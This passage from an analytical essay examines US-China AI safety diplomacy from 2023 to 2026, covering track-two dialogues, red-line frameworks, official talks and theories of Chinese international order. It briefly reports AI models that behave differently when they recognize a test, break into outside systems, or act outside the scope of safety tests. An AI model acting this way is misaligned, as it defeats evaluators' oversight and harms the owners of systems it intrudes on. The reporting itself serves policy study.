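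Xiao Qian, the deputy director of CISS, has made more modest proposals. In May 2026 Xiao called a sweeping framework for cooperation "unrealistic". In September, *Beijing and Washington Can Build AI Safety Despite Mutual Distrust* (Xiao, 2026) suggested that the governments begin by naming emergency contact points in the relevant agencies. Xiao saw the clearest opportunity for early cooperation in preventing misuse by non-state actors, for example through voluntary lists of cyber activities that both sides would consider unacceptable. Xiao also wanted a joint technical group to meet regularly about malfunctions of frontier models. These are all confidence-building measures, since none would limit what either country develops. Xiao thought the two governments might find it easiest to show goodwill on AI's effects on children, jobs and education, which are less politically sensitive.

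Sun Chenghao, also of CISS, would extend the agreement that humans should control nuclear weapons to other nuclear powers and add detailed rules for assessing risks. Sun considers a complete ban on AI in nuclear command systems unrealistic, so the two countries would have to agree which uses to rule out. Such an agreement would set a real limit, but it would be hard to verify because neither country would readily let the other inspect its nuclear command system.

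Dong (2026), at the same institution, supports verification more strongly. In *Safety of AI needs proof, not promises*, Dong disagrees with the many people who want to rebuild trust first and cooperate afterwards, arguing that "the order is wrong". Dong's model is Cold War arms control, which used satellites and inspections so that neither side had to rely on the other's goodwill. Dong wants repeatable third-party tests of models' most dangerous abilities before release, and tamper-evident records of what models do afterwards. The checks would have to be designed on the assumption that someone might cheat, because models may behave differently when they recognize a test. Dong does not propose a cap on training, so the checks would verify safety claims rather than compliance with an arms-control-style limit.

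Dong also shows how far Chinese experts differ on vocabulary. The Venice signatories wanted developers to present a "safety case", a detailed argument that a system is safe. Dong says that "safety case" and other American terms have become tools of industrial policy, used to shield favored companies and justify export controls. A Chinese official could accept the requirement while objecting to the term.

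Hardly anyone in the published record argues from a Chinese theory of order. Dong's argument contradicts the relational view that cooperation depends on trust built up over time. Xiao comes closer to that view, saying that official talks need a minimum of mutual confidence and advising both governments to avoid new sanctions just before a meeting, though any experienced negotiator might give that advice. In *Inflection Point in an Era of Distrust* (March 2026), Xiao doubted that the two countries could become partners in AI and based their shared responsibility on the danger they could jointly create. Edelman also says that mutual interest, rather than mutual trust, has kept the Brookings series going.

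Arguments based on rank are nearly as rare. An essay from the China Institutes of Contemporary International Relations, a leading think tank, argues that only China and the United States can bring other countries together behind an effective framework. That claim is about their power, and unlike Yan Xuetong, the essay does not require either country to obey a rule first. Cai Cuihong, who makes reciprocity the main condition for cooperation, also insists that a few technological powers must not turn AI governance into a closed club.

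The lack of theory in these dialogues is only moderate evidence of how the Chinese participants think. They are trying to persuade foreigners, and an American official is more likely to respond to "trust, but verify" than to an argument about tianxia. They may sound less like their foreign counterparts when they talk among themselves.

### What reached governments

Noema's *AI Safety Is A Global Public Good* compares IDAIS with the Pugwash conferences, where Western and Soviet scientists met from 1957. There is fairly good evidence that a Pugwash proposal influenced Khrushchev. In September 1962, American and Soviet scientists at a Pugwash meeting in London proposed sealed automatic stations to detect underground nuclear tests. That December, Khrushchev wrote to Kennedy offering to accept three on Soviet territory. But the 1963 test ban did not cover underground tests.

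Human control over nuclear weapons is the closest parallel in AI. Brookings published the two teams' agreement on it in April 2024, and Xi and Biden reached much the same agreement that November. But the United States had already adopted the policy for its own arsenal in 2022, and in May 2024 an American official publicly urged China and Russia to do the same. Washington therefore didn't need to get the idea from the dialogue. The talks may have shown American officials that Chinese experts would support it, which would have been useful but is hard to document.

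Some sources also claim that track-two dialogues prepared the way for the official talks of May 2024. Tech Policy Press' *Trump-Xi Summit in Beijing Should Make Shared AI Risks a Priority* credits the Brookings series with helping to lay the groundwork, and an article in China-US Focus calls track-two talks an important foundation. Yet Ryan Hass, who interviewed Edelman and also takes part in the series, describes the official talks as "shambolic" and diplomatically unprepared. The experts may have helped bring the governments together, but evidently didn't get them to agree on an agenda.

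The incident channel of September 2026 has a longer history. The Venice signatories asked for incident reporting in 2024, and the Shanghai workshop on early warning took place in July 2025. Xiao proposed contact points on 3 September 2026, and Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent proposed the channel 17 days later. But Bessent's proposal also followed a summer in which American models broke into outside systems, and officials could see that problem without scholars' help. Since the proposal came from Washington, the Chinese scholars are more likely to have helped Beijing accept it than to have inspired it.

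Influence on a laboratory is somewhat easier to trace. In July 2025 the Shanghai AI Laboratory and Concordia AI published a framework for managing severe AI risks. It sets red lines and early warning signs for dangers such as self-replication, strategic deception, hacking and help with biological weapons. The laboratory then tested 18 leading models against them. Two of the laboratory's researchers had signed the Venice statement, which built on the red lines from Beijing, and the laboratory co-hosted the Shanghai meeting that July. IDAIS is probably one source of the framework, though similar frameworks from American companies are another.

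According to *Scientists Call For International Cooperation on AI Red Lines*, the organizers say that Chinese officials "expressed enthusiasm" about the Beijing red lines. Enthusiasm at a private meeting is not a commitment, and the organizers have an interest in reporting it. *The Annual AI Governance Report 2025* (2025), published by the ITU, a UN agency, cites the Ditchley and Beijing statements, but citing them is far from adopting them as policy.

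The ideas from the dialogues that appear in US-China agreements required the least of governments. No agreement between the two countries requires an international audit, registration of large models or checks on another country's training runs. If the dialogues had strongly influenced the agreements, at least one of these more demanding proposals should have been adopted. Two worried governments might well have thought of the less demanding ones themselves.

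### Who takes part, and why

The statements exaggerate how widely people agree, because organizers invite people interested in catastrophic risk and only those who accept the final text sign it. Fifteen signatures from China show that fifteen well-placed people accepted a proposal, but not how common their view is among Chinese engineers or officials. The signatory lists from 2023 to 2025 include people from Zhipu, ByteDance and Stepfun, but nobody from DeepSeek, Alibaba or Moonshot. On the American side, someone from Anthropic signed, but nobody from OpenAI or Google DeepMind did.

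Many Chinese participants also have ties to the state. The 2024 CISS team included two retired senior colonels who had worked at the military's National Defense University, and a director from the China Institutes of Contemporary International Relations, which foreign researchers widely link to the Ministry of State Security.

These ties make the Chinese signatures somewhat more informative. Fu Ying would be unlikely to sign three statements that favor some form of international checking if the leadership strongly objected. But officials may tolerate a proposal because it has no chance of adoption, or because it makes China look responsible. The participants also do not always repeat the official line. Xiao, for example, criticized Beijing for not setting out a clear public agenda for the renewed talks, which let the United States shape it.

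A harsher view is that Beijing uses these talks to gather information or gain time. The first official talks, in 2024, give some reason for suspicion. According to the Carnegie Endowment, the Americans brought technical experts to discuss extreme risks, while the Chinese brought foreign policy experts who wanted export controls lifted. Chinese participants in the unofficial talks could have similar hopes.

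Track two is openly meant for gathering information, however, and both sides do it. Edelman wants participants to help one another understand where the technology is heading. An American who describes a test for dangerous abilities might reveal what the test would miss. A Chinese scholar who explains how Beijing makes decisions gives Americans information they can't easily get elsewhere. Which side gains more depends on the topic, and the exchange is probably least favorable to the United States when participants discuss the details of closed models.

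The charge that the talks serve to delay a rival is weaker. Talks slow a rival down only if the rival waits for them, and Washington tightened its controls on advanced chips in 2022, 2023 and 2024 while the Brookings series continued. A fairer complaint is that the series is slow. After fourteen rounds, its main published results are two glossaries, some general principles and papers on military AI, including Sisson's *Steps toward AI governance in the military domain*.

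Suspicion also affects who is willing to attend. Xiao writes that Chinese and American researchers have fewer and fewer chances to meet, and that they should not have to worry that an honest technical discussion will make later travel harder. Someone sent by their government to collect information would have less to fear from their own side. The scientists most likely to stay away are the independent ones, from whose views the other country would learn more.

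## Do ideas of order explain China's conduct in official talks?

By February 2026 the Brookings and Tsinghua teams had met fourteen times to discuss AI, and their governments had met once. The official record is short, but if Chinese ideas of order influence China's AI policy, the influence should be visible in it.

### From Geneva to Shenzhen

Presidents Biden and Xi agreed to the talks at their summit near San Francisco in November 2023, and officials met in Geneva on 14 May 2024. Tarun Chhabra of the National Security Council and Seth Center of the State Department led the American delegation. Yang Tao, head of the foreign ministry's department for North America and Oceania, led the Chinese one. According to Geopolitechs' *China Announces New U.S.-China AI Dialogue After Trump Visit*, the science ministry, the economic planning commission, the industry ministry and the Cyberspace Administration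 played supporting roles. China therefore brought agencies that regulate AI but put diplomats in charge.

The two sides issued no joint statement. Washington called the talks "candid and constructive" and said it had raised the misuse of AI, including by China. Beijing called them "in-depth, professional, and constructive" and said it had objected to American restrictions on its AI industry. It also wanted the United Nations to take the central role in governing AI, which Washington did not endorse. That August the two governments agreed in principle to a second round, but it did not take place before Biden left office.

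Biden and Xi did make one specific commitment, affirming in Lima on 16 November 2024 that humans should keep control over decisions to use nuclear weapons. The chronology in CCTV News' *世界周刊丨中美AI “拐点”？* (2026) describes the pledge in much the same terms as the White House did, and adds that both leaders promised to develop military AI prudently and responsibly. The leaders did not say how either country could check the other's compliance.

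The two governments then spent most of 2025 bargaining over tariffs, chips and rare earths. AI safety returned to the agenda when President Trump visited Beijing in mid-May 2026. On 19 May, Chinese foreign ministry spokesperson Guo Jiakun announced that the leaders had agreed to launch a government dialogue on AI. The White House made no formal announcement at the time. Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent told CNBC that the "two A.I. superpowers" would set up a protocol on best practices to keep powerful models away from non-state actors. Trump told Fox News that he wanted some guardrails, but that it was hard to agree on them with a competitor. Two months later, the governments had announced few details, according to *Renewed US-China AI dialogue serves US security interests* (Chow, 2026).

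Officials finally held a second round of AI talks in New York on 20 September, as part of their eighth round of trade consultations. Bessent and Vice Premier He Lifeng led both the AI and trade talks, and Bessent proposed the incident channel. By the end of Xi's visit to Washington from 23 to 25 September, the two governments had agreed on the channel and a regular dialogue, with the next round in November (Xinhua, *China, U.S. agree to establish AI dialogue*, 2026).

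It is unclear whether the November round took place. On 11 November Sputnik, the Russian news agency, reported in a Chinese headline that the two countries had launched a new round, but the speech it quoted had Bessent saying only that work on a new round had begun. In a Caixin commentary on 24 November, *中美人工智能对话，下一步该谈什么*, Abiri (2026) still described the round as scheduled for that month. Because its outcome is unknown, the round can't yet be used as evidence for or against any explanation of China's conduct.

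It is also unclear whether the channel is running yet. Kevin Rudd, a former Australian prime minister who heads the Asia Society, told CCTV News around the start of October that he understood it already was. But in November Bessent, who was responsible for setting it up, said the two countries were still establishing it.

Trump and Xi met again in Shenzhen on 19 November. The next day Bessent said they had agreed that humans should always be involved in military decisions that use AI, according to Reuters' *Trump, Xi agreed that military AI decisions should involve humans, Bessent says* (2026). In the same interview he gave a narrower version, that no major military operation should begin without human involvement. Under the narrower version, a general could order an attack and leave every choice of target to a machine. *Trump and Xi agreed to keep humans in charge of military AI* (Udinmwen,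 2026) notes that neither side had explained how the understanding would work. Either version would go further than the Lima pledge, which covered only nuclear weapons.

### Five explanations

| Explanation of China's conduct | What it predicts | What would count against it |
|---|---|---|
| Ideas of order | China treats AI as part of the whole relationship, settles principles first and lets quarrels elsewhere interrupt the talks | China accepts practical terms early, or keeps talking through a serious quarrel |
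| Less computing power | China asks for chips and wants limits on the leader | China turns down chips, or makes agreements without them |
| Growing concern as its models near the frontier | China becomes readier to talk as its own models become more dangerous | Concern rises and China's conduct doesn't change |
| Bureaucratic control | China's demands change with the ministry in charge | A new ministry asks for the same things |
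| Reaction to American policy | Talks start and stop with Washington's interest in them | China starts or stops talks on its own schedule |

Several of these explanations could be true at once, and most events fit more than one. Suppose an observer is 20% confident that relational ideas shape China's conduct. China then agrees to a dialogue, which is 90% likely if they do and 80% likely if China is simply pursuing its interests. The observer's confidence should rise only to 22%. Suppose instead that an unrelated quarrel leads China to break off AI talks that clearly benefit it. If this is 30% likely under relational ideas and 5% likely otherwise, the observer's confidence should rise from 20% to 60%. Most events so far resemble the agreement to talk, in that nearly every explanation predicts them.

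### Diplomats in 2024, trade officials in 2026

The Geneva delegation is some of the best evidence for a relational explanation. China included technical regulators but put its department for North America in charge. Geopolitechs infers that China saw the dialogue as part of a wider effort to steady relations with Washington, much like earlier talks on climate. The leaders of the American delegation were also security officials and diplomats, but they specialized in technology.

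But a government that had come mainly to protest against chip controls would also have sent diplomats. Chinese ideas of order also don't easily explain why AI passed from the foreign ministry to the trade team two years later. China more likely made that change because Trump had given the subject to Bessent, whose usual Chinese counterpart is He Lifeng.

Global Times' *China, US hold first dialogue on AI* (2026) reports that China's commerce ministry called the New York meeting the first AI dialogue under the trade consultation mechanism. The headline of Wallstreetcn's *商务部：中美双方就人工智能进行了首次对话* (2026) left out the mechanism, so a reader might think the Geneva talks had never taken place. The ministry also said that follow-up work would continue under the mechanism, which gives the ministry some control over what comes next.

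The agenda changed along with the ministry. In Geneva the Chinese talked about global governance and the role of the United Nations, while in New York the main proposal was a practical warning system. Bessent made that proposal, so the change is weak evidence for the bureaucratic explanation. China's handling of American chips is better evidence of bureaucratic politics. In DigiChina's *What Trump and Xi achieved in Beijing, and what they left unresolved*, Lizzi Lee of the Asia Society Policy Institute describes a dispute between security hawks, who fear dependence on American chips, and officials who put development first. Lee thinks actual shipments will show which side is winning.

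### Who set the pace

The timing of the talks fits changes in American policy best. The talks began when Biden wanted them and lapsed after Trump returned to office. Geopolitechs describes Trump's administration as lukewarm at first. The talks resumed when it became interested.

If China valued regular meetings for their own sake, as relational theory suggests, it should have tried hard to keep them going, but 28 months passed between the Geneva and New York talks. Trump's lack of interest explains much of the gap. However, Biden was still president for the first eight months, and for most of that time both governments were on record as wanting a second round. China may have pressed for one in private, but it did not publicly treat the missing round as damage to the relationship.

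Concern about AI also helps explain when the talks resumed. Anthropic released its Mythos model to a limited group in April 2026, a month before the Beijing summit. Lee writes that Chinese officials first suspected American hype, or a pretext for denying China access. They then began to worry that American companies could build powerful hacking tools and withhold them from China, leaving Chinese telephone networks and other infrastructure exposed. This worry gave Beijing a reason to want rules on misuse and a way to communicate in a crisis.

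But this fear was of American models, not of Chinese models approaching the frontier. Evidence of danger from Chinese models came later. The German Marshall Fund's *A Small Opening for Global AI Safety* (2026) includes Moonshot's Kimi K3 among the models that acted outside the intended scope of safety tests that summer. Chinese regulators had already adopted the prevention of loss of control as a principle in September 2025, but no official talks followed until Washington was ready. Concern may have made Beijing more willing to talk, but it doesn't seem to have been enough to bring about a meeting.

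### Chips, trade and Taiwan

*The U.S. and China are quietly talking AI guardrails* (Roytburg, 2026) reports that China complained about chip controls in Geneva and that loosening them was among Xi's main requests in Washington. We would expect this from the side with less computing power. We would also expect that side to want the leading country to show restraint, and in September Xi called for safeguards while Trump resisted them, as described in the headline of The Business Times' *‘Under human control’* (2026).

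China's response to the chips it could buy is harder to explain by self-interest. Washington approved sales of Nvidia's H200, a capable chip but not the best, and Beijing held up the purchases. In November Bessent told CNBC that Chinese orders had been few. Self-interest could still be the reason, since a country that fears being cut off may prefer its own slower chips. But if the self-interest of the weaker side explains both buying and refusing American chips, then it, like relational theory, can explain nearly anything.

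Trade seems to have had priority over AI. The AI round was still pending when the Board of Trade that the two governments created after the May summit held its first meeting, by video, on 13 November (Ng, 2026, *Trump, Xi signal closeness in Shenzhen even as trade, tech disputes linger*). The leaders had extended their trade truce only to 10 January 2027. If the truce lapses and Beijing keeps talking about AI, that would suggest it values the AI talks for themselves. If Beijing stops, that would be consistent with both relational theory and ordinary bargaining.

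Taiwan is a harder test for the relational explanation, because the dispute has evidently not stopped Beijing from making commitments on AI. In July 2024 China suspended nuclear talks over American arms sales to the island. But in October Washington approved about $2 billion more in arms for Taiwan, and three weeks later Xi made the pledge on nuclear weapons in Lima. In December 2025 the Trump administration announced a package worth about $11 billion, and five months later Xi agreed to the AI dialogue.

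Qin Yaqing could answer that leaders repair relationships at summits, so we should expect commitments there even after a quarrel. The record is consistent with this, since nearly every known step forward, from the 2023 plan for talks to the incident channel, came out of a meeting between the two presidents. But presidents everywhere want something to announce after a summit. George Chen of The Asia Group told Ng that the two sides might choose relatively easy subjects to show results and build trust. He was talking about farm products, but a nuclear pledge that restated existing American policy was also fairly easy.

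### Two accounts of the same meetings

The governments' accounts of the Lima pledge nearly match, but their accounts of the Oval Office meeting on 24 September 2026 differ. *‘Always under human control’* (Stan 2026) quotes a Chinese readout in which Trump says the two countries should "maintain dialogue and strengthen cooperation on AI". Hours before the meeting, Trump had posted that he wanted to leave AI "exactly where it is" and that China agreed. Each side thus attributed its own position to the other. The White House had published no readout by the next morning, so the Chinese readout was at first the only official account of what Trump said about AI at the meeting.

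The accounts also differ on rank. In May Guo spoke of "two major AI powers" that should work together, while Trump said the United States was leading "by a lot" and Bessent called it the undisputed leader. China's language fits both the idea of sovereign equality and a country's interest in being recognized as a peer. It does not fit the idea of a hierarchical order, unless Beijing expects to be at the top later.

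China was more flexible about the United Nations. In Geneva it pressed for the UN to have a central role, but Xinhua's short announcement of the September agreement does not mention the UN. The two governments use different terms for AI because Trump ordered the American government on 29 September to use "super intelligence" instead, as CCTV News reported.

Some Chinese wording resembles the scholars' theories. In the September readout, Xi says the two countries should "draw on each other's strengths, not guard against each other", which is close to Ren Xiao's view that states can gain from their differences. But the words Xi repeats most, about keeping AI under human control, don't come from any Chinese theory of order. Roytburg observes that they echoed what speakers, including the computer scientist Yoshua Bengio, had told the UN Security Council a day earlier. Xi had also used them in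 Shanghai in July, so he didn't borrow them for the occasion.

The strongest support for Qin is the order in which the two sides reached their agreements. According to relational theory, a government would define its relationship with another country before discussing technical terms. In May the two sides agreed to describe their relationship as one of "constructive strategic stability", and four months later they agreed on the incident channel. In Shenzhen Xi called building such a relationship an unprecedented undertaking.

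This reading of the sequence has two problems. China has proposed such labels since at least 2013, when it wanted a "new model" of relations between major countries, and they have the practical advantage of committing Washington to treat China as an equal. China also accepted Bessent's warning system within a week of his proposal, without first insisting on a statement of principles about AI.

### Washington by the same test

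Trump's conduct fits relational theory at least as well as Xi's. Ng reports that in Shenzhen Trump praised his "very special relationship" with Xi and said the two countries would never have a problem while both men were in charge. Trump had met Xi at the airport in September, and in November Xi did the same for him, which he had not done for any other foreign leader since taking power in 2012. Shih Chih-yu would see these greetings as an exchange of gifts, though Trump gave first.

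Washington also tied AI to trade. Trump assigned AI to his treasury secretary, who was already negotiating tariffs. In Shenzhen, Trump said he would ask Xi to do more for American farmers. The White House titled its fact sheet on the September visit *President Donald J. Trump Advances a Fair and Reciprocal Relationship with China* (2026), using the language of his tariff policy.

China is also not alone in valuing talks before they produce results. Chow reports that former American officials favored the dialogue even if only for its own sake. Jeannette Chu, a former export control attaché in Beijing, said it would show Washington where Chinese AI was going and where it was vulnerable. If Chinese officials want talks for the same reasons, relational theory is not needed to explain their interest.

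The American government could easily be mistaken for the relational side in the record of 2026. Qin might welcome this, since he thinks relationships matter in every society, though more in Confucian ones. But if both governments behave this way, the theory can't explain what is distinctive about China. The American approach also changed greatly between Biden's specialists and Trump's personal diplomacy, with no comparable change in American culture, so a change of leader can evidently affect diplomacy more than an inherited idea of order.

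Trump spoke of a bond between two men, while Xi spoke of how two major countries should get along. This difference may matter later, because if Beijing worked to keep the AI dialogue going under a US president with no personal tie to Xi, that would be better evidence for Qin's view than anything so far.

### The theorists and the leadership

The case that scholars have influenced policy starts with their positions. Xiong and colleagues note that the four theorists they review, Qin, Ren, Yan Xuetong and Zhao Tingyang, hold influential posts in government, universities or think tanks. Qin led China Foreign Affairs University, and in February 2004 he lectured the Politburo on world affairs. But the lecture came eight years before he published his relational theory in Chinese, so although it shows he had access to the leadership, it doesn't show that they adopted the theory.

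Vocabulary shared by scholars and officials is weaker evidence, because the scholars may have taken it from the officials. In October 2013 Xi told officials that China's diplomacy should strive for achievement. The next year Yan published an article explaining and defending the change from keeping a low profile to striving for achievement. Yan had written about morality and power before Xi took office, so he may have helped make the new policy easier to accept, but Xi used the phrase first. Zhao's first book on tianxia and President Hu Jintao's slogan of a "harmonious world" both date from 2005, too close together to tell whether either influenced the other.

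The state also encouraged the theories. Xiong and colleagues trace the ambition for a Chinese theory of international relations to a 1987 seminar in Shanghai, where officials as well as scholars called for a national effort to build one. Three of the four theorists studied abroad, and several of the theories keep the usual Western focus on states. The theories' resemblance to official policy could therefore come from shared education and political surroundings.

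Xiong and colleagues conclude that nobody can firmly establish a direct correlation between the theories and particular policies. They think China's foreign policy elite probably knows the ideas, and that understanding them may help outsiders anticipate policy. This seems about right for AI too, where the evidence of influence is better for technical specialists than for these theories. Regulators wrote about loss of control before Xi spoke of it in public, but no comparable record connects relational order or tianxia to the decisions in these talks.

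Alastair Iain Johnston, a political scientist at Harvard, gives a historical reason for caution about inferring China's conduct from its officials' vocabulary. In *Cultural Realism* (1995), he found that Ming officials often used Confucian terms to praise virtue and winning without fighting, but favored force when China was strong. Yuan-kang Wang later made a similar argument about China's use of force.

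Surveys provide only a little evidence on this question. Feng, He and Li's *How China Sees the World* (2019) reports surveys of Chinese international relations scholars at an annual conference in Beijing from 2014 to 2017. It is useful on how those scholars saw Chinese power and relations with the United States, but it predates the AI talks, and its respondents were scholars, not negotiators. In a 2024 Ipsos poll, 83% of Chinese respondents said that products using AI had more benefits than drawbacks, against 39% of Americans. Ipsos cautions that its Chinese respondents are more urban, educated and affluent than the population. The result suggests that Beijing faces little public pressure to slow AI down, but the poll doesn't measure views on international order.

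### One country, several orders

Johnston also doubts that China has a single attitude to international order. In *China in a World of Orders* (2019), he argues that there is no single order for China to support or overthrow. He identifies at least eight, each covering an issue such as military affairs, trade, information or political development. China accepts some, rejects others and is willing to live with the rest.

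He wrote before the official AI talks began, but his argument fits them well because AI belongs to several of these orders at once. On military affairs, Xi accepted a shared rule about nuclear weapons. On trade, China demands an end to American export controls while drafting controls of its own. On information, it defends its right to decide what chatbots may say. An official could consistently hold all three positions, and no single theory of relationships, rank or sovereignty would predict them all. American negotiators would do better to ask what Beijing wants on each issue than to look for one Chinese approach to AI.

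This account describes China's positions better than it explains them, since one could sort any government's conduct by issue after the event. Johnston's earlier *Social States* (2008), a study of China's entry into security institutions between 1980 and 2000, offers part of an explanation. It argued that taking part in these institutions changed some of what Chinese officials wanted. On this view, China signed the 1996 nuclear test ban partly because it cared about its standing with other states, even though the treaty limited its weapons program and brought little material reward.

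Johnston's argument is close to Qin's claim that relationships change interests, but Johnston tested his against explanations based on material gain, and it doesn't depend on anything peculiar to Chinese culture. An AI dialogue could change officials in both countries in the same way, whatever their reasons for starting it. The officials in Johnston's study met regularly for years, while American and Chinese officials have held only two confirmed rounds of talks on AI, and both delegations changed leaders between rounds.
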